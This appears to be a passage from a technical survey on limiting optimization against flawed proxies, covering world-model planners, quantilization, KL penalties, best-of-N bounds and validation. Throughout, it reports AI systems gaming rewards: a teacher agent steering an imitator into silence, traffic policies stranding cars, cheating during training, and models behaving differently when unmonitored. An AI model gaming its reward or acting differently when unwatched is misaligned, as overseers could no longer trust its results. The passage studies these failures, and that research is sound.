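Recent planners often use world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change after a given action. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested several of these models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* using the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those and repeats. On a task where an agent must get through a door in a wall, 56 percent of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds. The success rate dropped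 to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling.

Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier plan had solved. This happened for 14 to 68 percent of the solved problems in seven combinations, and for at most 8 percent in the other six.

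Other studies also give mixed results:

- In *CriticJEPA* (2026), the error of the executed plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 optimization steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling.
- Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the effort spent on a single planning decision. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, but both of the lost successes came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence.
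- *HaM-World* (2026) reports the best results when the planner looks 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of four tasks was between 9 and 86 percent lower than at the usual 6.
- *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow gradients with planners that draw random samples. All of them overestimated their return by similar amounts, so there was no sign that the stronger optimizer exploited the model more.

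A developer can handle this variation by measuring how much search is useful. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) uses development episodes to set a search budget for each model and task, and fixes it before the final evaluation. The aim is to save computation while losing no more than a chosen amount of performance, but the procedure is close to validation in model selection. It requires real outcomes because predicted costs don't reveal the problem. In the door task, the predicted cost was barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from those that worked.

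Other remedies often work better than limiting the search. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the planned actions from the states that the world model predicted, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. With this penalty and all 30 rounds of search, success on the door task rose to 76 percent, compared with 56 percent when the original planner was stopped at its best round. Part of the world model's error was systematic, because some position labels in its training data were wrong. A model retrained on corrected labels reached 82 percent.

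A planner can also fail because of the quantity it optimizes. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94 to 26 percent as goals moved further away. Under a strict step limit, replacing the cost function with an estimate of how hard each state was to reach raised success on the distant goals from 20 to 92 percent with the same model, so the drop alone doesn't justify planning less far ahead. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the model on the trajectories its planner produces. If this works, it narrows the gap between proxy score and true value without ruling out any plans.

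Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use a penalty that depends on which actions the training data cover. They start with the model's prediction of how much better the planner will do than a policy that always chooses one fixed action. They then subtract the model's estimated error multiplied by a measure of how much the two policies' action distributions differ, which gives more weight to actions that are rare in the data. If the result is clearly negative for even one fixed action, the data don't support trusting the planner. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed a version of this test lost 0.06 on average compared with the best action, and the others lost 0.38.

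This penalty suits a learned model better than a penalty based on the number of plans, because the model may be completely wrong about an action that never appears in its training data. More video from the same source wouldn't help, so Kim and colleagues try out the missing actions and add the results to the data.

### When the reward is learned too

In most of these experiments, the planner has the correct goal, and its errors come from its model of the world. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, test the reverse case. Their planner uses an accurate simulator but learns its reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. At each step, a policy that imitates the training data proposes a plan, and the planner samples 256 action sequences around that plan and executes a weighted average of them. Searching harder means giving more weight to the sequences with the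 highest learned reward.

On a simulated running robot with labels from crowd workers, harder search reduced the true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, it raised the return from 884 to 980. The clearest failure came when a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking in 97.6 percent of those they could decide. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none with hard search.

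With more labels, hard search became helpful on one task but more harmful on another. On the drawer task, it reduced the return from 707 to 504 with 500 artificial labels but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On the plate-sliding task, it reduced the return from 950 to 436 with 500 labels and from 977 to 319 with 2,000. A penalty that shrinks automatically as the number of labels grows would have allowed more search in both tasks.

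Bakshi and Bose derive a different penalty, which requires an estimate of how much the reward model's error varies across the candidate plans. Call the standard deviation of this error σ. If the planner picks the single best of N candidates, the true gain over a random candidate is at least

gain in learned reward − σ√(N − 1)

No smaller deduction is safe for every error distribution with this standard deviation. This deduction grows much faster with the number of candidates, N, than a penalty based on √(ln N). Going from 16 to 256 candidates multiplies √(ln N) by 1.4 but the deduction by about 4.

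For example, suppose the learned rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.2. The guaranteed gain is then about 0.7 with 4 candidates, 1.0 with 16, 0.8 with 64 and −0.4 with 256. If σ is as large as the standard deviation of the learned rewards, no way of choosing among the candidates can guarantee a gain.

Spreading the choice over several good candidates reduces the deduction, and Bakshi and Bose worked out the weights that give the best guarantee. They estimated σ from 100 pairs of candidate plans ranked by true return. On the drawer and plate tasks, the resulting planner kept 86 to 94 percent of the imitating policy's return, which made it the safest of the remedies they tried. However, it was overcautious where more search would have helped.

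Outside a simulation, a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. If that person makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the clips, σ will come out too small and the planner will search too hard.

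## Penalizing distance from a trusted policy

A base policy can show whether a careful person would ever carry out a given plan, unlike a count of plans, decision points or bits of code. The company in the earlier examples could train one on records of how its experienced staff handle complaints, then penalize plans the staff would rarely choose.

### From weights to distance

Structural risk minimization (SRM) accepts any weights that add up to at most 1, provided the designer fixes them before seeing the data. A base policy's probabilities add up to 1, so they can serve as the weights. If π₀(p) is the probability that the base policy chooses plan p, the penalty for that plan is

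√( (ln(1/π₀(p)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

This penalty replaces 2^(−b) in the description-length penalty with the probability that the base policy gives the plan. With 200 labelled cases and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 for a plan that the base policy chooses one time in ten, and 0.21 for one that it chooses one time in a million.

In the earlier table of six plans, the false promise of a refund had a measured error of 0.10, and answering from the help pages had 0.11. Suppose the staff would choose the help pages 30 percent of the time and the false promise 0.1 percent of the time. Leaving out the part of the penalty that depends on δ, error plus penalty is 0.231 for the false promise and 0.165 for the help pages, so SRM selects the help pages. If the measured errors stayed the same, SRM would select the false promise once there were more than about 11,700 customers per plan. SRM rules out a plan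 at every sample size only if the plan has probability zero, which makes its penalty infinite.

A system can also pick at random among several plans. PAC-Bayes bounds cover this case (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If the designer fixes π₀ in advance and there are at least eight examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution π over plans satisfies

average true error ≤ average measured error + √( (KL(π‖π₀) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

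The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π departs from the base policy:

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over plans of π(p) × ln( π(p) / π₀(p) )

The divergence is zero when π matches the base policy, and it grows as π favors plans that the base policy rarely chooses. If π always picks the same plan p, the divergence is ln(1/π₀(p)). If the base policy is uniform over n plans, this equals ln n, the capacity of a finite class. Picking at random among several plans reduces the penalty. With a million equally likely plans and 200 cases, the penalty is 0.22 for always taking the best-scoring plan and 0.17 for picking at random among the best 10,000.

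This penalty also shrinks as labels accumulate. Developers who train language models on a learned reward commonly keep the strength of the penalty fixed instead. They maximize

expected proxy score − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The best policy for this objective gives each plan a probability proportional to π₀(p) × exp(score/β). More labels don't weaken the penalty, but the developers have to choose β themselves.

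### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to stay near a base policy while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to such a maximizer is a quantilizer, which works as follows:

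1. Rank the base policy's plans by proxy score.
2. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. To prove this, let h(p) be the harm done by plan p, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer gives each plan it keeps a probability of π₀(p)/q and gives every other plan zero. (If a plan straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) No plan's probability therefore exceeds π₀(p)/q, and

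expected harm ≤ sum over plans of (π₀(p)/q) × h(p) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If the staff's replies cause two cents of harm on average, the quantilizer's cause at most two dollars on average. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's plans ends in disaster, at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's does. But if the base policy's rate is one in 100, the bound allows every one of the quantilizer's plans to end in disaster.

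The worst case occurs when all the harmful plans are among the top scorers. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was an exploit with the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an exploit 10 percent of the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 63 percent of the time.

The quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q), or 4.6 when q = 0.01. But limiting the KL divergence to 4.6 gives weaker protection than using the quantilizer. A policy within that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38 percent, whereas the quantilizer can raise it to at most one in 10,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the increase in probability, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one very unlikely plan far more likely.

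Quantilization's guarantee requires no labelled examples, so their independence does not matter. The guarantee holds for any error in the proxy, including systematic error. But it requires a base policy with very little expected harm, which someone has to establish, and establishing it by testing takes independent trials. With q = 0.01, quantilization could raise the disaster rate from one in 100,000 plans to as much as one in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident that the base policy's rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

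The factor of 1/q also applies to a choice among whole plans. If the system quantilizes separately at each step, the factors multiply, so two steps at q = 0.01 can multiply the expected harm by 10,000.

### Does a safe amount of optimization exist?

The designer still has to choose q, and a larger q lowers performance. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem about capable agents and catastrophe came up earlier, also prove a result about limited optimization. Both results concern how much information a proxy reward r̂ carries about the true reward r*, measured by the mutual information I(r*; r̂). The designer has to communicate at least that many bits.

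Suppose any average value below V† counts as a catastrophe. For a fully capable agent to avoid one, the proxy must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximizes the best reward function someone could choose without any information about people's preferences or the environment. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these chances.

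The KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because that outcome may be impossible, so the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can attain at least one.

In the paper's simplest case, an outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. If one outcome in a million is safe and V† is 0.5, the KL factor is about 9 bits. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a billion, the designer must supply at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes, which is quite practical. But for a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. How worrying the bound is depends on these guesses.

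The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one blackout is terrible gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the number of groups to identify could still be enormous if the outcomes within a group tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the extension still assumes that rewards are independent between groups. Human preferences follow broad patterns, so a designer who can describe those patterns may need far fewer bits.

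The result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' law, uses a KL penalty. The agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P‖P₀)

Here P₀ picks at random among the policies that are best for an agent with no information about the environment or people's preferences. A higher λ means more optimization. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy of at most that many bits, used with some λ above zero, gives a better average result than P₀. The only condition is that some of the policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others.

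At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀. If the proxy tends to be higher for better policies, a slight increase in λ shifts probability toward them.

The law states that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not how to find either. The designer may already have a proxy for which no amount of optimization helps, and the guaranteed gain could be tiny. The law is a reason to look for an intermediate amount of optimization, but it doesn't support any particular β or q.

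### When the base policy only imitates people

A base policy is often a model that predicts what trusted people would do, and its predictions can be wrong. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty toward such a model can fail to keep a capable agent's behavior close to what those people would do.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't an ordinary distance. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still very close to the people by the measure used in training, KL(people‖imitator). An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

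An ideal imitator would make this mistake in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that considers every possible program for predicting human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well and any simple event that has never happened, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then searches for the policy with the highest reward. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so the data can't reduce the longer one's weight relative to the shorter one's.

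If the change adds Δ bits to each program, the imitator must assign at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its probability to programs that switch to maximizing reward. An agent can therefore wait for the event, switch to a nearly optimal policy and accumulate a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits over its lifetime. Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a number related to the value the agent is aiming for, but not on how safely the people behaved.

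Collecting more human behavior helps very little. Some simple events occur as the data grows, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The problem resembles the one with short plans, because a thorough imitator can't rule out simple behavior, and "maximize the reward" is simple to describe.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for a conversation of 256 tokens.

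With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing, which counted as neutral and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which continued silence was the most likely next step and used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway toward the same behavior. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of cases and over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

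A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behavior that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they're right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the base policy, which models them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unnatural behavior with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that the agent would find a dangerous strategy. The theory also requires the behavior to be simple because it earns a high reward, and silence was simple for other reasons. The runs used one base model and one reward, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had learned too little. Spreading the same total KL budget over longer conversations left silence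 about as common with 10 nats and made it more common with 20, so a low divergence per token doesn't show that a KL limit is safe.

Quantilization can't fully avoid the problem either. The factor of 1/q multiplies the imitator's expected harm, including harm from actions that people would never take. If the imitator gives such actions a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it to one in 100.

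Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the correct model is among those considered, any policy within a KL limit of the cautious imitator is also within that limit of the person. The agent asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues don't test an approximation.

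### Regret bounds for best-of-N

Best-of-N also stays near its base policy, since it makes any plan at most N times as likely as the base policy does. Its expected harm is therefore at most N times the base policy's, the same guarantee that a quantilizer has with q = 1/N. A series of papers has bounded its regret when the proxy is imperfect. Regret is how far the chosen plan's expected value falls short of that of a good comparison policy π*. The plans in these papers are a language model's responses to a prompt.

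Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the proxy's squared error, averaged over responses from the base policy, is ε². They also assume that the base policy covers the good responses. Their measure of coverage is

C = average of π*(y) / π₀(y) over responses y from π*

If π* always gives one response that the base policy gives one time in 50, C is 50. Every method has cases in which its regret is at least ¼√(Cε²), however much computing power it uses. With C = 50 and ε = 0.05, no method can guarantee a regret below about 0.09.

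For best-of-N with scores between 0 and R, and N large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + √(Nε²)

The first term falls as N grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because the system increasingly selects responses that the proxy overrates. The second term follows from the same argument as the 1/q bound, with squared error in place of harm. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the average squared error can't exceed Nε². Bakshi and Bose's deduction of σ√(N − 1) grows at the same rate as the second term.

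With the best N, which balances the two terms, regret shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, and offer a method whose regret shrinks in proportion to ε. It maximizes the proxy score minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in each response's probability from the base policy. The method gives zero probability to responses that score below a threshold. For the rest, it multiplies the base policy's probability by a factor proportional to how far the score exceeds the threshold. With a KL penalty instead, this factor grows exponentially with the score, and the method can fail to achieve the best rate whatever the value of β.

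If R = 1, C = 50 and ε = 0.01, the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 0.17 for best-of-N with its ideal N of about 290, and 0.07 for the new method. The new method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows, because a separate parameter controls the penalty. But setting that parameter correctly requires knowing C and ε, and designers usually know neither.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable view of best-of-N by measuring success as the win rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than a random one from the base policy. Apart from ties, their measure of the proxy's error is the share of random pairs of responses that the proxy puts in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it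 still gets worse if N is too large.

Their remedy is to draw N candidates and pick one at random from the best-scoring fraction 1/M. As N grows, this becomes quantilization with q = 1/M. Its regret is at most a constant times

M × (share of pairs in the wrong order) + (part of π* that exceeds M times π₀) + 1/N

The designer can now increase N freely, because only M determines how far the system departs from the base policy. Sriraman and Block also prove that this rule is optimal under a distance penalty that applies only to probability above M times the base policy's. This gives quantilization a justification besides its limit on harm.

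The win rate is a reasonable measure when people can only say which of two responses they prefer. It's a poor measure of safety, because a slightly awkward reply and a reply that empties a customer's bank account both count as one loss. A method could be optimal for the win rate and still cause a disaster one time in 100.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain a bound for best-of-N that doesn't grow with N. The price is a much stronger assumption, since the bound uses the proxy's largest error on any response instead of an average. As N grows, the bound approaches

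largest error × ( √C₁ + √C₂ )

C₁ is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of giving one of the proxy's top-scoring responses, and C₂ is the same quantity for the truly best responses. If the top-scoring responses have a total probability of one in 100, √C₁ is 10, and a maximum error of 0.1 is enough to make the bound useless for values between 0 and 1. Exploits are responses with very large errors, so the bound offers little help against them.

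The paper's main subject is soft best-of-N, which picks among the N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(b × score). A small b keeps the choice close to random. With 100 candidates, scores between 0 and 1, and b = 2, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most 1.9, compared with at most 3.6 for ordinary best-of-100. Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a strong and a weak reward model, treating another language model's judgments as the true value. With the weak reward model, performance fell when N was large, and softer selection reduced the drop.

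All these methods treat an unusual response as suspect even if the proxy scores it correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and instead penalize responses for which the reward model's internal features are hard to predict. They train a small network to predict these features on typical responses. A large prediction error means the response is probably unlike those the network trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the response's score.

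On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and fell only to 81.1 percent. On a harder set of reasoning tasks that the small network was not trained on, ordinary best-of-512 got 1.7 percent right and the penalized version got 11.0 percent. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, at 22.1 percent. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly on those tasks, and the penalty only partly corrected for this.

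### Letting the proxy's accuracy set the limit

The designer of a quantilizer would like to choose q from evidence about the proxy. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) proposes that the agent should estimate how reliable its representation of the goal is and limit its optimization accordingly. One simple version estimates the proxy's quality with a generalization bound, like those in model selection, and sets q from that estimate. Gillen argues that this would make alignment easier because the proxy would only need to be good enough for limited optimization, and that developers could combine it with methods for learning what people value.

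The arithmetic can be simple. Suppose a bound shows that the average gap between proxy score and true value is at most e across the base policy's plans. By the 1/q argument, the average gap for the quantilizer is at most e/q. Its expected true value is therefore at least

average proxy score of the top fraction q − e/q

If the base policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this gives:

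| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed value, e = 0.05 | Guaranteed value, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | **1.25** | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | −0.08 | **1.92** |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 | 1.67 |

As in Demski's proposal, a more accurate proxy justifies a stricter selection. But here e includes systematic error, so q stops shrinking once more data no longer improve the proxy. People can estimate e from ordinary plans without carrying out the extreme ones. However, they have to measure the true value of those ordinary plans, and a modest sample can miss a rare exploit that accounts for most of the average gap.

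One commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objected that classical learning theory predicts that neural networks should overfit, when in practice they often don't. If so, a classical bound could make e far too large and restrict the agent unnecessarily. Another commenter pointed out that the capacity of the model representing the policy already limits optimization, even without an explicit penalty. In the Lunar Lander experiment, for example, the largest policy networks did worse in the real simulator. A reply cautioned against relying on this effect without a better formal understanding of it. This effect would also tend to weaken as developers build larger models, whereas they can keep q fixed.

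## Checking that the limit works

A designer who has limited the search must still check whether the limit is in the right place by measuring how good the chosen plans are. The capacity penalty is not enough to show this, because it covers only sampling error.

### Scoring each class twice

The most direct test compares two scores for the plan that the search picks in each class:

1. Starting with the smallest class, find the plan with the highest proxy score.
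2. Try that plan on fresh cases, and record both its proxy score and a costlier judgement that is closer to true value.
3. Plot both scores against capacity, and stop widening the search where the costlier judgement turns down.

The company that handles complaints could use customers' ratings as the proxy, then phone the same customers a month later to ask whether the problem was resolved. Suppose it does this with 200 customers per class:

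| Plans in class | Good ratings | Resolved a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 89% | **78%** |
| 10,000,000 | 95% | 41% |

The ratings alone would favor the largest class, where the search has found something like the false promise of a refund. The fall from 78 to 41 percent is far too big to be chance, but the rise from 76 to 78 percent could easily be, since each figure has a margin of error of about six points. The company may as well stop at 1,000 plans, because a narrower search has fewer chances to find a failure that the phone calls don't reveal.

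Checking the proxy's accuracy on ordinary cases instead of using the second score can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, then used these judges to train other models to write stories. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters stood in for true value. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the models trained with them wrote worse stories. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge of the same size, which was much less accurate on the fixed set, the writer's rating was 542 at that step. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods,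 so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

A downturn can also come too late to serve as a warning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks both the true reward and the proxy while language models learn by trial and error. In two models, cheating began when the true reward dropped, but in two others it began when the true reward merely stopped rising. A developer should therefore inspect the chosen plans wherever the proxy keeps improving and the more laborious judgement doesn't.

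### Why held-out cases wear out

Practitioners usually prefer such tests to theoretical bounds, mainly because the held-out cases are used to compare only the finalists. With 200 cases and a 5 percent chance of failure, the correction for comparing four finalists is about 0.11, compared with 0.21 for a bound that covers a million plans. The smaller correction holds no matter how the search found the finalists, provided it never used the held-out cases. But Sutherland notes that validation reveals little about how much is lost by restricting the search to the chosen classes. It can't show how good the best plan outside them would have been.

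This advantage disappears if the developer keeps reusing the same cases. Suppose 20 plans each handle 80 percent of cases well, and their mistakes are unrelated. If people judge all 20 on the same 100 cases, the best score will be about 87 percent on average. With 1,000 such plans, it will be about 92 percent. A developer who redraws the classes and retests after each disappointing result is making the same kind of comparison, even if they test only one plan at a time.

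*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces several failures of learning programs to one mechanism, scoring many items and keeping the one with the highest score. One of these failures is oversearching, which course notes from UMass Amherst (2014) define as selecting worse models as the search space grows.

Jensen and Cohen discuss three remedies. A Bonferroni adjustment divides the acceptable chance of error among the comparisons, as the union bound does. Cross-validation rotates which part of the data is held out. Randomization testing repeats the whole search on shuffled labels to see how high the best score gets by luck. A developer can also set aside a final batch of cases and use it only once. But none of these methods corrects a mistake that the judges make every time.

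### Failures too rare for the test

A plan that fails badly once in 1,000 uses will get through 100 trials without a failure about 90 percent of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. After 100 clean trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent.

A failure can be rare among the candidates but common among the plans the search selects. In the earlier best-of-N example, one candidate in 1,000 was an exploit with the highest proxy score and a true value of −20. A hundred random candidates will probably contain no exploit. If the testers instead run the whole selection 100 times, they have an 80 percent chance of seeing an exploit when each selection has 16 candidates, and 96 percent when it has 32. Tests should therefore use the same search breadth as the deployed system.

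Noticing an exploit is much easier than finding the best limit. In that example, expected true value falls from 0.91 with 16 candidates to 0.79 with 32. Because a few disasters dominate the average, testers would need roughly 11,000 selections at each number of candidates for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. The company could make a few hundred phone calls per class, but probably not 11,000. For severe harms, the company would do better to limit what any plan can do, for example by capping payouts.

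### The class declared and the search performed

A capacity penalty depends on the number of plans in the declared class, but the system may have compared far fewer plans than that, or far more. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, argued that the penalty should depend on the search. *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection* (Domingos, 1998) estimates a model's error on new data from the search that led to it. He applied the method to CN2, a program that learns if–then rules. The new version was more accurate than the standard one on a large majority of data sets, and its models were simpler. In *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* (1999), he removed some artificial assumptions and obtained a simpler formula, which was equally accurate and produced still smaller sets of rules.

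Domingos (2000) points out in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that the same model can have different expected errors depending on how the learner found it. So a plan that someone proposed before seeing any ratings deserves more trust than the same plan picked because it had the highest rating of a million. Domingos also thinks complexity penalties are too harsh on large classes, because they are calculated as if the learner searched the whole class.

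*An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification* tests Domingos's claim that overfitting comes from the number of models a learner tries, and that complexity matters only because it usually rises with that number. The experiments used polynomial models on 30 data sets, and the results supported the claim at the 5 percent significance level.

Counting the plans compared doesn't by itself give a guarantee. Suppose a search makes ten improvements in a row, each time comparing 20 variations of the current plan. It scores 200 plans, but which 200 depends on the data, and it could have reached about 20^10, or 10 trillion, different plans. With 200 labelled cases, the penalty would be 0.15 for 200 plans fixed in advance and 0.29 for all the plans the search could have reached. The union bound justifies only the larger penalty. Domingos's method estimates the expected error. This estimate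 may be more accurate, but it doesn't cover the worst case.

The more dangerous mistake is to count too few plans. Suppose the company declares a class of ten scripts, but its staff chose those ten from 5,000 they had already tried on the same customers. The right count is then at least 5,000. The declared count is also too low if the system stores high-scoring plans from earlier runs, a helper program filters the candidates before the main program sees them, or developers trained the system on the same ratings.

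Ratings from fresh customers would correct only the sampling error from such a hidden search. A system trained on last year's ratings could have learned that false promises raise ratings, and it would include that plan in this year's class of ten plans. Developers can reduce the problem by logging every use of the proxy, including uses in training. The direct test also helps, because a phone call a month later can expose a bad plan whatever its source.

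### Model size, samples and training time

The experiments on whether limiting capacity reduces exploitation give mixed results, partly because researchers have limited several different things.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that optimize a learned prediction of human preferences. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

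gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaks at about 55 candidates, it doesn't lose the whole gain until about 440,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but Aouad and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data.

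Unlike the number of candidates, the size of the policy hardly mattered. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both policies reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, because it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on other settings.

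Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a stronger effect of network size. They trained policies with nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings (traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses and an Atari game), varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway, but large ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the passengers in the merging cars stuck.

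Other limits had similar effects. When the traffic controller could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But four of the nine proxies caused no such harm. In a version of the game that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points.

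The findings about size probably conflict partly because Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, some of which may have been too small to represent the exploit, whereas both of Gao's policies were already capable language models.

Longer training doesn't always increase reward hacking (getting reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured). In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), doubling the training on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps left the rate of reward hacking almost unchanged.

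### Adapter rank and simple exploits

Developers often train a large model by adjusting only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the adjustment can take. The evidence so far gives little reason to use rank as the measure of capacity in a safety limit. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), the average reward on school mathematics problems stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as the rank rose from 8 to 128. That experiment didn't measure hacking, but it suggests that even a rank of 8 barely restricts what the model can learn. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports no noticeable difference between ranks 8, 16 and 32 in how strongly models learned to behave differently when unmonitored.

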